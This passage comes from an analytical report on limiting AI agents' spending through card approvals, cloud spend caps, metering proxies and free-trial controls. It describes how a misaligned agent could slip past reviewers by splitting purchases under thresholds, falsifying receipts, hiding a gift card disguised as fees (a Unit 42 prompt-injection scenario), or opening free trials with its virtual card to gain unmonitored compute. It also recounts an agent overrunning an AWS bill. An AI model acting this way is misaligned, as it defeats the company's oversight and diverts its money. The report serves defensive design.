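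It's unclear how far Link has since moved to automatic approval. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget for the agent. Yet according to Link's FAQ, each purchase still requires a passkey, face scan or fingerprint. Users of Meta's personal agent, Muse, also approve the total of every transaction, according to Stripe. Perhaps Link offers budgets only with some agents.

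If the company in the example approved every purchase, its ten agents would need at least 40 approvals a month to spend their $20,000. It would need only ten if it approved each agent's budget instead, but each approval would cover $2,000 of purchases the agent hadn't chosen yet.

Link's approval protects the amount better than the choice of product. If the price rises after approval, the agent has to ask again. But Link tells users that they approve only the proposed amount, and that they are responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* requires the agent to write a description of at least 100 characters for the user to read, but makes a list of items optional. An agent that wants a web-scraping program could describe it as help-desk software, and the user would see a plausible product and price.

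Vellum's *Key Concepts*, a guide to an AI assistant that works with Link, gives Link's cap as $500 per request and advises users to split larger purchases. A person still approves each part but may not notice the total.

### Thresholds and later reviews

Many companies save their strictest checks for payments that seem risky. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, 57% of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a callback to confirm outgoing payments. In a separate study, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments. Neither figure is specific to card purchases by agents, and few companies would count a $400 subscription as high-value.

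An approval threshold alone doesn't lower the maximum loss. If the company in the example required approval for purchases above $250, each agent could still spend its $2,000 a month in eight purchases of $250 without approval. The company would also need to cap the total that an agent can spend without approval. With a cap of $300 a month, the ten agents could spend $36,000 a year unapproved instead of $240,000, and whether they could spend the rest would depend on the approver.

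Reviewing charges afterwards avoids delays, and software can do some of the reviewing. Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* describes an AI reviewer that compares each card transaction with the customer's written expense policy. It recommends approval, rejection or human review, and customers can let it approve clear cases automatically. Ramp says early customers cut manual reviews by about 85%, with accuracy above 99%.

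Those are Ramp's own figures, and it doesn't explain how it measured accuracy. Accuracy can be high simply because few purchases are improper. If 1% break the rules, a reviewer that approves everything is right 99% of the time. For the example's agents, an 85% cut would reduce manual reviews from 200 a month to 30. But the AI reviewer relies partly on receipts and memos, which a Ramp agent supplies for its own purchases and could falsify.

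### What auditors found when they checked approvals

US government purchase cards provide some of the best evidence on human approvers. Each cardholder has an approving official, who authorizes purchases in advance or checks the statement and receipts later. For *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested purchases from July 2005 to June 2006. It looked for evidence that someone had properly authorized each purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods.

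| What the records lacked | Purchases above $50 | Purchases above $2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proper authorization | 15% | 35% |
| Independent receipt | 34% | 30% |
| Either or both | 41% | 48% |

The totals in the last row have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, which suggests that GAO tested roughly 100 purchases in each group. Larger purchases also needed competing quotes or a documented reason for not having them, so the higher failure rate for authorization may partly reflect a stricter test.

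A failed test means that evidence was missing, not that fraud occurred, and GAO didn't estimate the amount of fraud. It did find cases that a brief review should have caught. For 15 consecutive months, the only charges on one postmaster's card were for internet dating services, and the Postal Service authorized and paid every one. A Department of Agriculture employee sent more than $642,000 to her boyfriend over six years, until a whistleblower reported her.

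Some approving officials didn't review card statements, and others didn't know how. At the Department of Education, auditors estimated that officials hadn't approved 37% of monthly statements, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of the Interior gave its approving officials no training, and they reportedly said they didn't know how to review a purchase properly. At the Federal Aviation Administration, an official approved a statement that included cash advances the cardholder had taken at a casino.

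The next government-wide audit, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), was more reassuring. GAO sampled 300 of more than 17 million small purchases from fiscal year 2014 and estimated that 22% lacked complete approval records, with a margin of error of five percentage points. The rate was 23% at the Department of Defense and 13% at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Yet GAO found little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent purchases, either in the sample or in a targeted search. The two audits used different tests, so the lower failure rate doesn't prove that approvals improved.

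A sample of 300 is too small to rule out rare fraud. Even if it contained no fraud, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or 170,000 purchases in a population of 17 million. Still, the result suggests that an organization can have weak approvals and lose little money, probably because most of its employees are honest.

A company can't count on the same protection from its agents. If all ten run on one misaligned model, there may be no honest majority to keep losses down. A weak approval process could then cost the company most of its $20,000 a month, though it costs a government agency little.

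### How often people approve what an agent requests

People who answer many requests can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Most measurements of it come from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands on a computer.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. People seem to think harder about a whole plan than about each step.

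Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. An approver in the example might do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. But the approver might also do worse, because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an unwanted software subscription at a normal price looks harmless.

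Even a poor approver can be useful if every rejection leads to an investigation. Suppose the approver has a 13.6% chance of catching each unwanted $500 purchase, independent of the others. On average, about six would get through before the first rejection, costing about $3,200. If the chance were 5%, 19 would get through, costing $9,500. Both losses are well below the $20,000 that the ten agents could divert in a month. However, the approver's mistakes may not be independent. Someone who accepts one plausible but useless subscription will probably accept the next, and an agent can learn which descriptions get approved.

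An approver provides much less protection if a rejection has no consequences, because the agent can propose something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several permission requests and then watched the agent try another approach. This persistence is often useful, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary.

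Fewer approval requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately. Another first wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, including spending money. In a third, a model reviewed the actions.

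The rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but they also weakened protection. About 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead with the rules, compared with about 40% when people reviewed every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why the rules did worse. Participants may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests.

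Some users stop reviewing requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, requests were approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information to judge. But users who approve requests automatically can still be watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. A company could get some of that benefit by having an employee watch the agents' purchases as they happen and freeze a card when necessary.

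### A hidden item in the cart

An attentive approver can still approve a bad purchase if the screen leaves something out. Palo Alto Networks' *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes a scenario from the company's threat research team, Unit 42. A shopping agent looks for discounts on a scammer's website, where hidden instructions lead it to add a $100 digital gift card for the scammer to the user's cart and hide it from the display. If the approval screen shows only the total, the agent can explain the extra $100 as taxes or fees, and the user approves.

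Unit 42 constructed this scenario with the help of language models. It isn't an observed theft, and it depends on a badly designed approval screen. But a misaligned agent could do the same thing without a scammer's instructions, by adding a gift card for itself to a purchase the company wants.

In the example, a $400 subscription with a $100 gift card comes to $500, just within the purchase limit. If all ten agents did this four times a month, they would divert $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year, provided the sellers stocked gift cards. The company would also receive $16,000 of useful software each month, so nobody would complain about a missing product.

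The company can prevent this by showing the approver an itemized cart directly from the seller. On Link's approval screen, the agent supplies any item list, so the list offers little protection against a deceptive agent.

Even an accurate item list may leave out what the approver needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. An approver could see a correct request for a $300 data subscription and not know that another agent bought the same data last week. The request should therefore include the task the purchase is for and recent payments to the seller from all ten cards.

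### What a review costs

The value of a five-minute, $5 review depends heavily on the size of the purchase. The table shows what share of purchases must be unwanted for the review to break even, assuming the company would otherwise lose the full price of each unwanted purchase.

| Purchase | Review cost as a share of price | Break-even if the reviewer catches every unwanted purchase | Break-even if the reviewer catches half |
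| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 25% | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| $100 | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| $500 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| $2,500 | 0.2% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250 |
| $10,000 | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $25,000 | 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

A five-second glance by the same employee costs far less, about eight cents. If glances caught 13.6% of unwanted purchases, as in Anthropic's experiment, they would pay for themselves on $100 purchases even if only about one in 160 was unwanted. Quick approvals can therefore make financial sense while letting most bad purchases through. A company that worries about what a misaligned agent could do with the money may want more careful reviews than the savings alone would justify.

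### The pressure to raise thresholds

The US government has repeatedly raised its micropurchase threshold, above which stricter purchasing rules apply. Congress set it at $2,500 in 1994, and it rose to $3,000 in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service. It was $3,500 for most purchases when GAO published its second audit in 2017, and rose to $10,000 later that year. An inflation adjustment raised it to $15,000 in October 2025.

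Inflation explains only part of the increase. US consumer prices slightly more than doubled between 1994 and 2025, which would have raised the original $2,500 to about $5,400.

A few months before that adjustment, *Optimizing Procurement*, by three Navy officers (Agha, Casken and Hinson, 2025), proposed a $25,000 threshold for the Defense Department. The officers argue that low limits burden contracting offices with purchases that cardholders could make themselves, and that units with urgent needs wait too long. They estimate that each purchase that no longer goes through a contracting office saves $70. The government-wide figure is similar. The card programme's reported savings of $1.7 billion a year, divided by the 22.8 million purchases made in fiscal year 2011, come to about $75 each.

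Link gives two figures for how long a spend request stays open, 10 minutes and 30 minutes. Both are too short for an agent that works while its user sleeps.

A higher threshold can also save attention for the purchases that matter most. In the year that GAO first audited, an official who reviewed only purchases above $2,500 could have examined 44% of the spending by checking 3% of the transactions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues that a reviewer who can read five agent requests carefully will start approving by habit when there are 300. Its results come from modelling, not from tests on people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers supports the idea.

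The savings per purchase are small compared with the amounts at risk. A saving of $70 is 0.7% of a $10,000 purchase. It would disappear if easier buying led the department to waste one more purchase in every 143 at $10,000, or one more in every 357 at $25,000. Agha and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit could increase fraud and recommend data analysis and strong audits to compensate. Larger purchases don't automatically get more attention, either. In GAO's first audit, nearly half of the purchases above the threshold failed the tests.

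A misaligned agent can also avoid review by keeping every unwanted purchase below the threshold, whereas the size of an honest employee's purchases depends on the job. The reviewer would then see only the agent's legitimate large purchases, which might make the agent seem more trustworthy. To counter this, the company could also send a random sample of small purchases for review. If it checked one in ten, an agent that made eight unwanted purchases a month would have a 57% chance of having at least one reviewed, though the reviewer would still have to recognize it as unwanted.

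The Department of the Interior went further than setting a higher threshold and gave cardholders blanket authority for most small purchases. GAO recommended that the department document purchase requests and approvals, but the department replied that this would cost more than it saved. GAO answered that an agency can approve broad categories of purchases in advance without making the approval unlimited.

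The company in the example could similarly ask each agent for a monthly purchasing plan that lists sellers, products and prices. An employee would approve ten plans instead of 40 or more purchases, and Anthropic's figures suggest that people examine plans more critically. The approval server could then accept purchases that match the plan and send the rest to the employee. The server would need item details from the seller to stop an agent from buying a different product at the planned price.

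## What can an agent run up on accounts billed later?

An issuer can enforce a card limit only when a seller requests a payment. Many cloud companies and AI providers offer postpaid accounts, which let customers use a service first and pay later. While the usage builds up, the issuer receives no authorization request, so it has nothing to decline.

The agent starts a server or calls an AI model, and the provider records the usage. The provider's billing system then turns those records into charges, which can take a day or more. At the end of the month, the provider sends an invoice and charges the card on file. If the card issuer declines the charge, the company still owes the money, because its agent has already used the service.

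Suppose one of the agents in the example can use a company cloud account as well as its own card. The account allows $500 of usage a day, and the provider invoices monthly. At the rental price given earlier, $500 a day keeps seven H100 GPUs running around the clock, while the card's monthly limit pays for one.

In a 30-day month, the agent can use $15,000 of cloud services. The card's $500 purchase limit blocks the payment, but the $15,000 debt remains. The table assumes that the invoice arrives on the third day of the next month, and that the provider suspends an account 14 days after a payment fails. The last column assumes that each of the ten agents has its own account.

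| When the usage stops | Days of usage | One agent | Ten agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the end of the month | 30 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| When the invoice arrives | 33 | $16,500 | $165,000 |
| When the provider suspends the account | 47 | $23,500 | $235,000 |

In 47 days, the ten agents could run up almost as much on accounts billed later as their cards allow in a year ($240,000), and they could also spend their card budgets during that time.

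### The $6,531 AWS bill

In May 2026, an agent reportedly ran up a $6,531.30 bill for its operator on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in about a day. The main account is Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May, the agent asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could build an index of the network. It mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

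The operator had given the agent full access to AWS, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The agent decided it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus other services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, duplicating everything. DN42 members estimated a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator noticed when AWS charged the card, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

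The amount comes from the operator. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that the operator first posted that the agent had cost too much, then emailed DN42's mailing list about an hour later with the figure and a request for donations. Kelly cautions that outsiders can't independently check these messages. The request for donations also gave the operator a reason to exaggerate, and one DN42 member had suspected a scam from the start. The servers described could plausibly have produced a large bill, but the exact figure is uncertain.

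Nothing in these reports suggests that the agent was misaligned. It seems to have had a poor sense of what the job required and no limit on what it could rent. Its charges for one day exceeded three months of the card budget for an agent in the running example. A $500 purchase limit would have blocked the charge to the operator's card, but the operator would still have had to negotiate with AWS over the debt.

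### Alerts, quotas, prepaid credit and hard caps

Cloud and AI companies offer several controls on usage, and their names can be misleading. A budget often only sends an alert while usage continues. A quota limits how much a customer can use at one time, such as the number of servers or requests per minute, so it limits the rate of spending, but the total can keep growing.

Prepaid credit limits usage to roughly what the customer has already paid, unless an automatic top-up buys more when the balance runs low. A hard cap stops usage once it reaches a set amount.

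Even a hard cap usually takes effect late, because the provider has to measure the usage first. The possible excess is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. The table compares the example's $500 a day with two faster cases: the DN42 agent and a theft that InfoQ also describes. In the theft, attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, then used them to run up $14,000 in AI model charges in a day.

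| Spending per day | Excess after a 10-minute delay | After one hour | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | $3 | $21 | $500 |
| $6,531 | $45 | $272 | $6,531 |
| $14,000 | $97 | $583 | $14,000 |

A quota makes a slow spending cap safer. If the agent can't use more than $500 a day, a cap that takes effect a day late allows at most $500 of overspending.

Some services avoid the delay by checking the price before the work starts. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a cap that rejects any quantum-computing task that would exceed the remaining budget. Checking the price first is harder for a server that runs until someone stops it, because nobody knows the final price when it starts.

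### What the providers offer in late 2026

AWS has begun offering a limited number of customers a monthly spend limit for each project. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops its resources. Most other customers rely on AWS Budgets, which can trigger actions but works from billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ. AWS describes the new limits as a type of AWS Budgets, so they may have a similar delay.

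AWS customers can also choose to block new resources about seven days before they would reach the limit. This could help when usage grows steadily, but there is no such warning when an agent spends $6,531 on its first day. An older AWS tool, Budget Controls for AWS, starts acting when spending reaches 90% of the budget. On a $2,000 budget, that leaves $200, which the DN42 agent would have spent in about 44 minutes.

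Google Cloud introduced spend caps in its billing console in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts*). Each cap covers one service in one project. According to Google Cloud, the eligible services are the Gemini API, Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. The caps therefore don't cover an agent's spending on ordinary virtual machines. To limit an agent to $2,000 across all four services, a company would have to divide the money between four caps.

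As of 2025, Microsoft Azure had a spending limit only for subscriptions that came with credit. Pay-as-you-go customers could set budgets, but these only sent alerts unless the customer built an automatic response to stop usage.

OpenAI lets customers set a monthly hard limit for a whole organization or one project, according to its *Spend limits*. The limit only triggers an alert unless the customer turns on enforcement. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists a hard limit for individual API keys among the errors. The company running the agents could therefore give each one its own key with a $2,000 limit.

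Anthropic caps each organization's monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on its tier, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. Customers with custom arrangements have no such cap. If the ten agents needed $20,000 of Anthropic's services a month, the company would have to be on the $200,000 tier, which allows ten times its budget. But the company could set a lower limit of its own, for the whole organization or for one workspace.

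| Provider | Hard cap | How quickly it acts | What can continue afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | Monthly, per project, for some customers | Possibly up to a day late | Data storage, for up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud | Monthly, for one service in one project | Faster than billing reports, but not instantly | Requests in progress, servers, storage and other services |
| Microsoft Azure (2025) | Only on subscriptions with credit | When the credit runs out | All pay-as-you-go usage |
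| OpenAI | Monthly, per organization, project or API key | After a short delay | Usage under other keys or projects, if the cap covers only one |
| Anthropic | Monthly, per organization or workspace | When recorded usage reaches the limit | Usage in other workspaces, if the cap covers only one |

All of these monthly caps reset, so like the card's limit they bound a rate.

Closing an account may not stop usage immediately either. If a customer cancels an OpenAI plan that bills after usage, access continues until the end of the calendar month. An agent that spends $500 a day could run up another $10,000 if the company cancelled on the 10th of a 30-day month and left the agent's key active. The company should revoke the key first.

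### Why providers avoid hard caps

Stopping a cloud service can take down a website or destroy data, whereas declining a card purchase only leaves the company without what it tried to buy. AWS calls reaching a spend limit "a disruptive experience" and designed the limits mainly for experiments and learning. It suggests them for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable. If nobody responds within 90 days of a pause, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

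Some of AWS's optional early controls have permanent effects too. If a customer lets AWS stop the most expensive resources before spending reaches the limit, AWS terminates some servers after saving copies of their disks. If a custom AI model runs on reserved capacity, AWS deletes both the capacity and the model's weights, and the customer has to train the model again. Google Cloud deletes nothing, but it leaves servers and storage running, and the customer keeps paying for them.

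These are good reasons not to put a hard cap on a hospital's patient records, but they're much weaker for an agent's test project, where a pause only delays work by a few hours. The risk comes when an agent shares a project with something like the company's website, because it can then take the website down by using up the budget, by accident or on purpose.

Providers also earn money from the usage that a cap would stop. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, treats OpenAI's record as evidence that sellers adjust caps to suit themselves. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI project limit that was meant to reject requests above a monthly amount. A customer later reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that support staff had confirmed the limits now only triggered notifications. Baker dates the return of hard limits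 to 22 July 2026.

The reason for the change isn't clear from these accounts, and complaints about interrupted services could explain it just as well as revenue. A company that set a cap in 2024 and never checked it again could have been without one for months. It can test a cap by setting it to a few dollars in a spare project and confirming that requests fail once spending reaches it.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

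*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) provides the broadest public evidence on agents that exceed their budgets. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects used to build or run AI agents, with terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates found. Of those 110, 63 are confirmed overruns between 2023 and 2026, and the other 47 mostly describe missing budget controls or request them.

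The catalogue doesn't give a failure rate, and Khan doesn't claim one. Khan chose projects partly because they had budget features or complaints about costs, then looked for failures. Nobody counted the agents that ran without trouble. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without budget-related search terms, 12 had at least one relevant report. That suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but a project with thousands of users would count even if only one of them had reported a problem.

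Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| The agent keeps retrying a failed step | 27 |
| Costs are missing or wrong in the records | 22 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies | 13 |
| The software has no overall budget control | 12 |
| Sub-agents multiply the spending | 11 |
| The software ignores settings meant for the provider | 6 |
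| Images or other media inflate the cost | 6 |

A second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with Khan, so the exact counts aren't reliable. But it's easy to see how retry loops run up a bill. An agent that fails at a step costing a few cents can repeat it thousands of times overnight, and each new call costs more because it includes the text of the earlier ones. In one extreme case, a component that only observed an agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

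The reported losses are modest. The largest was about $2,150, slightly more than one agent's monthly card limit in the example. A Claude Code user reported spending $235 in four days. Larger companies may keep bigger losses out of public issue trackers, so these figures don't show how bad an overrun can get. The cases are also mostly software faults, whereas a misaligned agent trying to gain computing power could spend steadily and avoid the sudden jump that exposes a loop.

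Developers often fixed the reported bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented the overrun before a user had paid for it.

### What the remedies cost

**Separate accounts.** If each agent has its own account or project, the company can pause one without affecting anything else and see which agent ran up the bill. The main drawback is the extra administration. AWS allows spend limits on up to ten projects, exactly enough for the ten agents in the example. The company should set the limits before the agents start, because AWS won't accept a limit below its estimate of likely spending, and a high bill in the previous month raises that minimum.

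Baker points out that each provider's cap covers only that provider's bill. If the company allowed each agent $2,000 a month at each of AWS, Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as $2,000 on its card, one agent could spend $10,000 a month and ten could spend $100,000. To keep the original $20,000 total, the company would have to divide each agent's $2,000 among the four accounts and the card, and some of the money would probably go unused in one place when the agent needed it in another.

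The agent also mustn't be able to change its own cap. Google lets project owners lift a cap, and a lifted cap doesn't trigger again that month unless they raise its amount. An employee who lifts a cap to let one job finish may therefore remove it for the rest of the month.

**Quotas and blocked machine types.** The company can block an agent's account from starting large servers or using expensive models. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends doing this and setting an alert for whenever an agent starts a large machine. AWS records that event within minutes, long before the cost appears in billing data. Such a block would probably have stopped the DN42 agent from starting its servers. However, an agent that does need a large machine has to wait for a person.

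Quotas need checking because providers may raise them. OpenAI automatically moves customers to higher tiers as their total credit purchases grow. Higher tiers generally allow more requests per minute, so an agent that spends more can gain the ability to spend faster.

**Prepaid credit.** If the company buys credit with the agent's virtual card, the card's limits apply again, because the issuer must approve each purchase. An agent that started the month with no credit could then use at most about $2,000 of services. New OpenAI accounts work this way, and so do most Anthropic accounts, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. Both companies also bill some customers after each month's usage, and the card doesn't limit those customers' usage in this way.

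Automatic top-ups can undo the benefit of prepaying if they draw on another card. OpenAI turns them on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, according to its *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. A monthly limit on top-ups is optional, and manual purchases don't count towards it. If the top-ups were charged to a corporate card with a $30,000 monthly limit, the agent's $2,000 of credit could grow to $32,000 in a month.

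The balance isn't an exact cutoff either, because OpenAI can process some usage after the credit runs out. It deducts the negative balance from the next purchase. Prepaying also ties up money. Credits at both companies expire after a year and aren't refundable, so a company that loaded $20,000 for ten agents and then shut them down could lose any credit it didn't use elsewhere.

A metering proxy is a program that sits between the agents and the AI providers, forwards each request and keeps a running total of the cost. It can combine spending at several providers, which a single provider's cap can't do. In Khan's tests, proxies and similar tools that added up costs after each call let one call go over the budget before refusing the next.

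To prevent that, a proxy can set aside the highest likely cost before each call and release the difference afterwards. Khan's default method set aside four to six times the actual cost. Running 100 calls at once that cost $1 each would therefore require $400 to $600 of free budget, though the proxy would soon release most of that money. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reserve close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The estimates are also unreliable for reasoning models, because their hidden intermediate text can be billed but isn't covered by the usual limit on output.

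The proxy has to check the budget and reserve from it in one step. When Khan let several sub-agents check a shared budget at the same time without that protection, they exceeded it in all 30 trials, but they never did with a proper lock on the total. The company must also keep the providers' keys in the proxy, because an agent with its own key could call a provider directly. A proxy that meters model calls doesn't count the cost of cloud servers, so the company still needs quotas on those.

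## What can an agent obtain without spending?

Card limits and cloud spending caps count dollars, so they don't restrict services that cost nothing. To attract customers, cloud companies and AI providers give away computing through free tiers, which are small allowances that usually renew each month, and trial credits, which new customers can spend for a limited time. Providers also offer promotional credits to startups, and some universities and cloud companies grant computing time to researchers who apply.

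None of this raises the example's $20,000 monthly maximum, because the provider bears the cost. But the ten agents would have the free computing on top of what their card budgets buy, and the company's statements would show no charge for it.

### What one account yields

The table shows the standard trial offers from Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions*.

| Provider | Credit for a new customer | Time to use it | Average per month | Usual check at sign-up |
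| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud | $300 | 90 days | $100 | Payment card and identity |
| AWS | Up to $200 | Six months | $33 | No card for most customers |
| Microsoft Azure | $200 | 30 days | $200 | Phone number and a card that isn't prepaid |

The three offers total $700 in credit, which, unlike the card limits, doesn't renew. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour for an agent on an efficient model. At that rate, $700 would keep one copy running for 29 days, if the credit covered a suitable model. If each of the ten agents obtained all three offers, they would have $7,000 between them, about 3% of what their cards allow in a year.

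Trial accounts are also a poor source of GPUs. Google Cloud doesn't let them add GPUs or request a higher quota, and AWS excludes services that would immediately use up the whole credit.

Google Cloud's free tier is worth less than its trial but has no end date. Each month it includes one very small server, 50 processor-hours on a service that runs customers' programs on request, and 2,500 minutes of software build time. That is far too little to run a large model, but enough for a program that stores files, waits for messages and calls a model hosted elsewhere. The company could probably stop such a program by cancelling the card behind the account, because Google Cloud suspends accounts whose payment method becomes invalid.

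Startup credits are much larger. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers $25,000 to $100,000, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Cloudflare (2026), which runs websites and software for other businesses, offers $100,000 to new startups that incorporate through Stripe. A single $350,000 award would exceed the $240,000 that all ten agents can spend on their cards in a year. An agent would normally need a plausible company to apply, which it would already have if its owner had given it a business to run.

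### How providers ration free computing

Each of the three cloud companies allows one trial per customer. Google Cloud excludes anyone who has paid for its services before, and AWS excludes anyone who has ever had an account. The company in the example probably buys from at least one of the three already, so an agent that signed up there in the company's name would get no trial credit. A misaligned agent would have to pose as a different customer to get the credit.

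Sign-up checks are meant to make free trials difficult to abuse. Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products* says that a valid card ties a trial to a real financial identity, and also recommends checking the device and the number of sign-ups from one network. Microsoft asks for a phone number and a card to confirm that account holders are people, not bots. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie.

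Some offers don't need a card. Bharath Y P's *creating free account in azure* (2026), a support answer on Microsoft's site, says that students can get $100 of Azure credit for 12 months with a school email address. AWS may still ask for a payment method to verify a customer's identity.

Trial accounts also close when the credit or the time runs out. Google Cloud stops everything in the account and deletes it after 30 days unless the customer upgrades. AWS suspends the account and erases it after 90 days. To keep its work, an agent has to upgrade to a paid account, where the card's limits apply to any payment, or move the work elsewhere.

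### Virtual cards as proof of identity

Suppose the company issues one of its agents a virtual card for a $400 software subscription, and the agent also enters the card number on Google Cloud's trial form. Google places a temporary hold of $0 to $1 to check the card but charges nothing. The hold is far below the $500 purchase limit, and a cloud seller will usually have one of the permitted category codes. The company's card is now on file for an account that the company doesn't know about.

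A provider can refuse a second trial on the same card, so what an agent can obtain depends on how many cards it can use as well as on their limits. The table assumes one trial per card number at a single provider. The $25 figure comes from Every's *‘AI & I’ with Emily Glassberg Sands*, in which Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, says a trial cost one large AI company that much in model use.

| Card numbers the ten agents have | Value of $25 trials | Value of $300 trials |
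| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, one per agent | $250 | $3,000 |
| 60, six per agent | $1,500 | $18,000 |
| 200, one for each $100 purchase in a month | $5,000 | $60,000 |

These are upper limits that assume the provider checks only the card. A provider would probably notice the sign-ups from one company's network long before they reached 200. Still, single-use cards limit spending well but also give agents the most card numbers to sign up with.

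Some providers refuse virtual cards, as Microsoft does for its pay-as-you-go accounts. Sands said that some AI companies had blocked them to stop trial abuse, but that about 15% of legitimate card payments to AI companies on Stripe come from virtual cards, so a complete block turns away real customers. Lin and Wang write in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's model can recognize virtual card brands from the number range and treat them as one sign of risk among several.

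The company can also have a person tie each card to one approved seller, so that a $1 hold from any other seller should fail. A zero-dollar card check could still go through unnoticed, as it can when an agent signs up for a subscription trial.

### The PurpleUrchin campaign

The PurpleUrchin campaign, the best-documented abuse of free computing, began before agents had cards. A group based in South Africa automatically opened free accounts and used them to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital coins by running calculations). Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, reported more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, all services that run software for developers.

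The campaign turned out to be far larger. By January 2023, investigators had found more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at Heroku, according to Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. It also left bills unpaid, including one of $190.

Morin estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month and the other providers $7 to $10. If all the Heroku accounts had been active for the same full month, they would have cost Heroku between $700,000 and $1 million. The actual monthly cost was probably much lower, because the group opened the accounts over many months and abandoned them when their allowances ran out.

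By Morin's estimate, the miners would have needed about $103,000 of GitHub's computing to earn $137. An agent that wanted the computing for itself wouldn't lose value by converting it to money. But each free account offered only two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and at $15 of computing per account, the agent would need about 133 accounts to match one card's $2,000 monthly budget.

Unit 42 doesn't report what ended the campaign. The loss of free plans probably mattered more than sign-up checks, which the group had learned to pass. Heroku announced in *Next Chapter* that it would stop offering free plans from 28 November 2022 because its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. That closed the group's largest known source of accounts, but honest users lost their free plans too.

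### Automated sign-ups in 2025 and 2026

Free accounts are worth more to abusers now that many include access to AI models. At the company with the $25 trials, only 4% of trials led to a paid subscription, so it spent $625 on trials for each paying customer. Sands said the vast majority of those trial users were abusers who never intended to pay.

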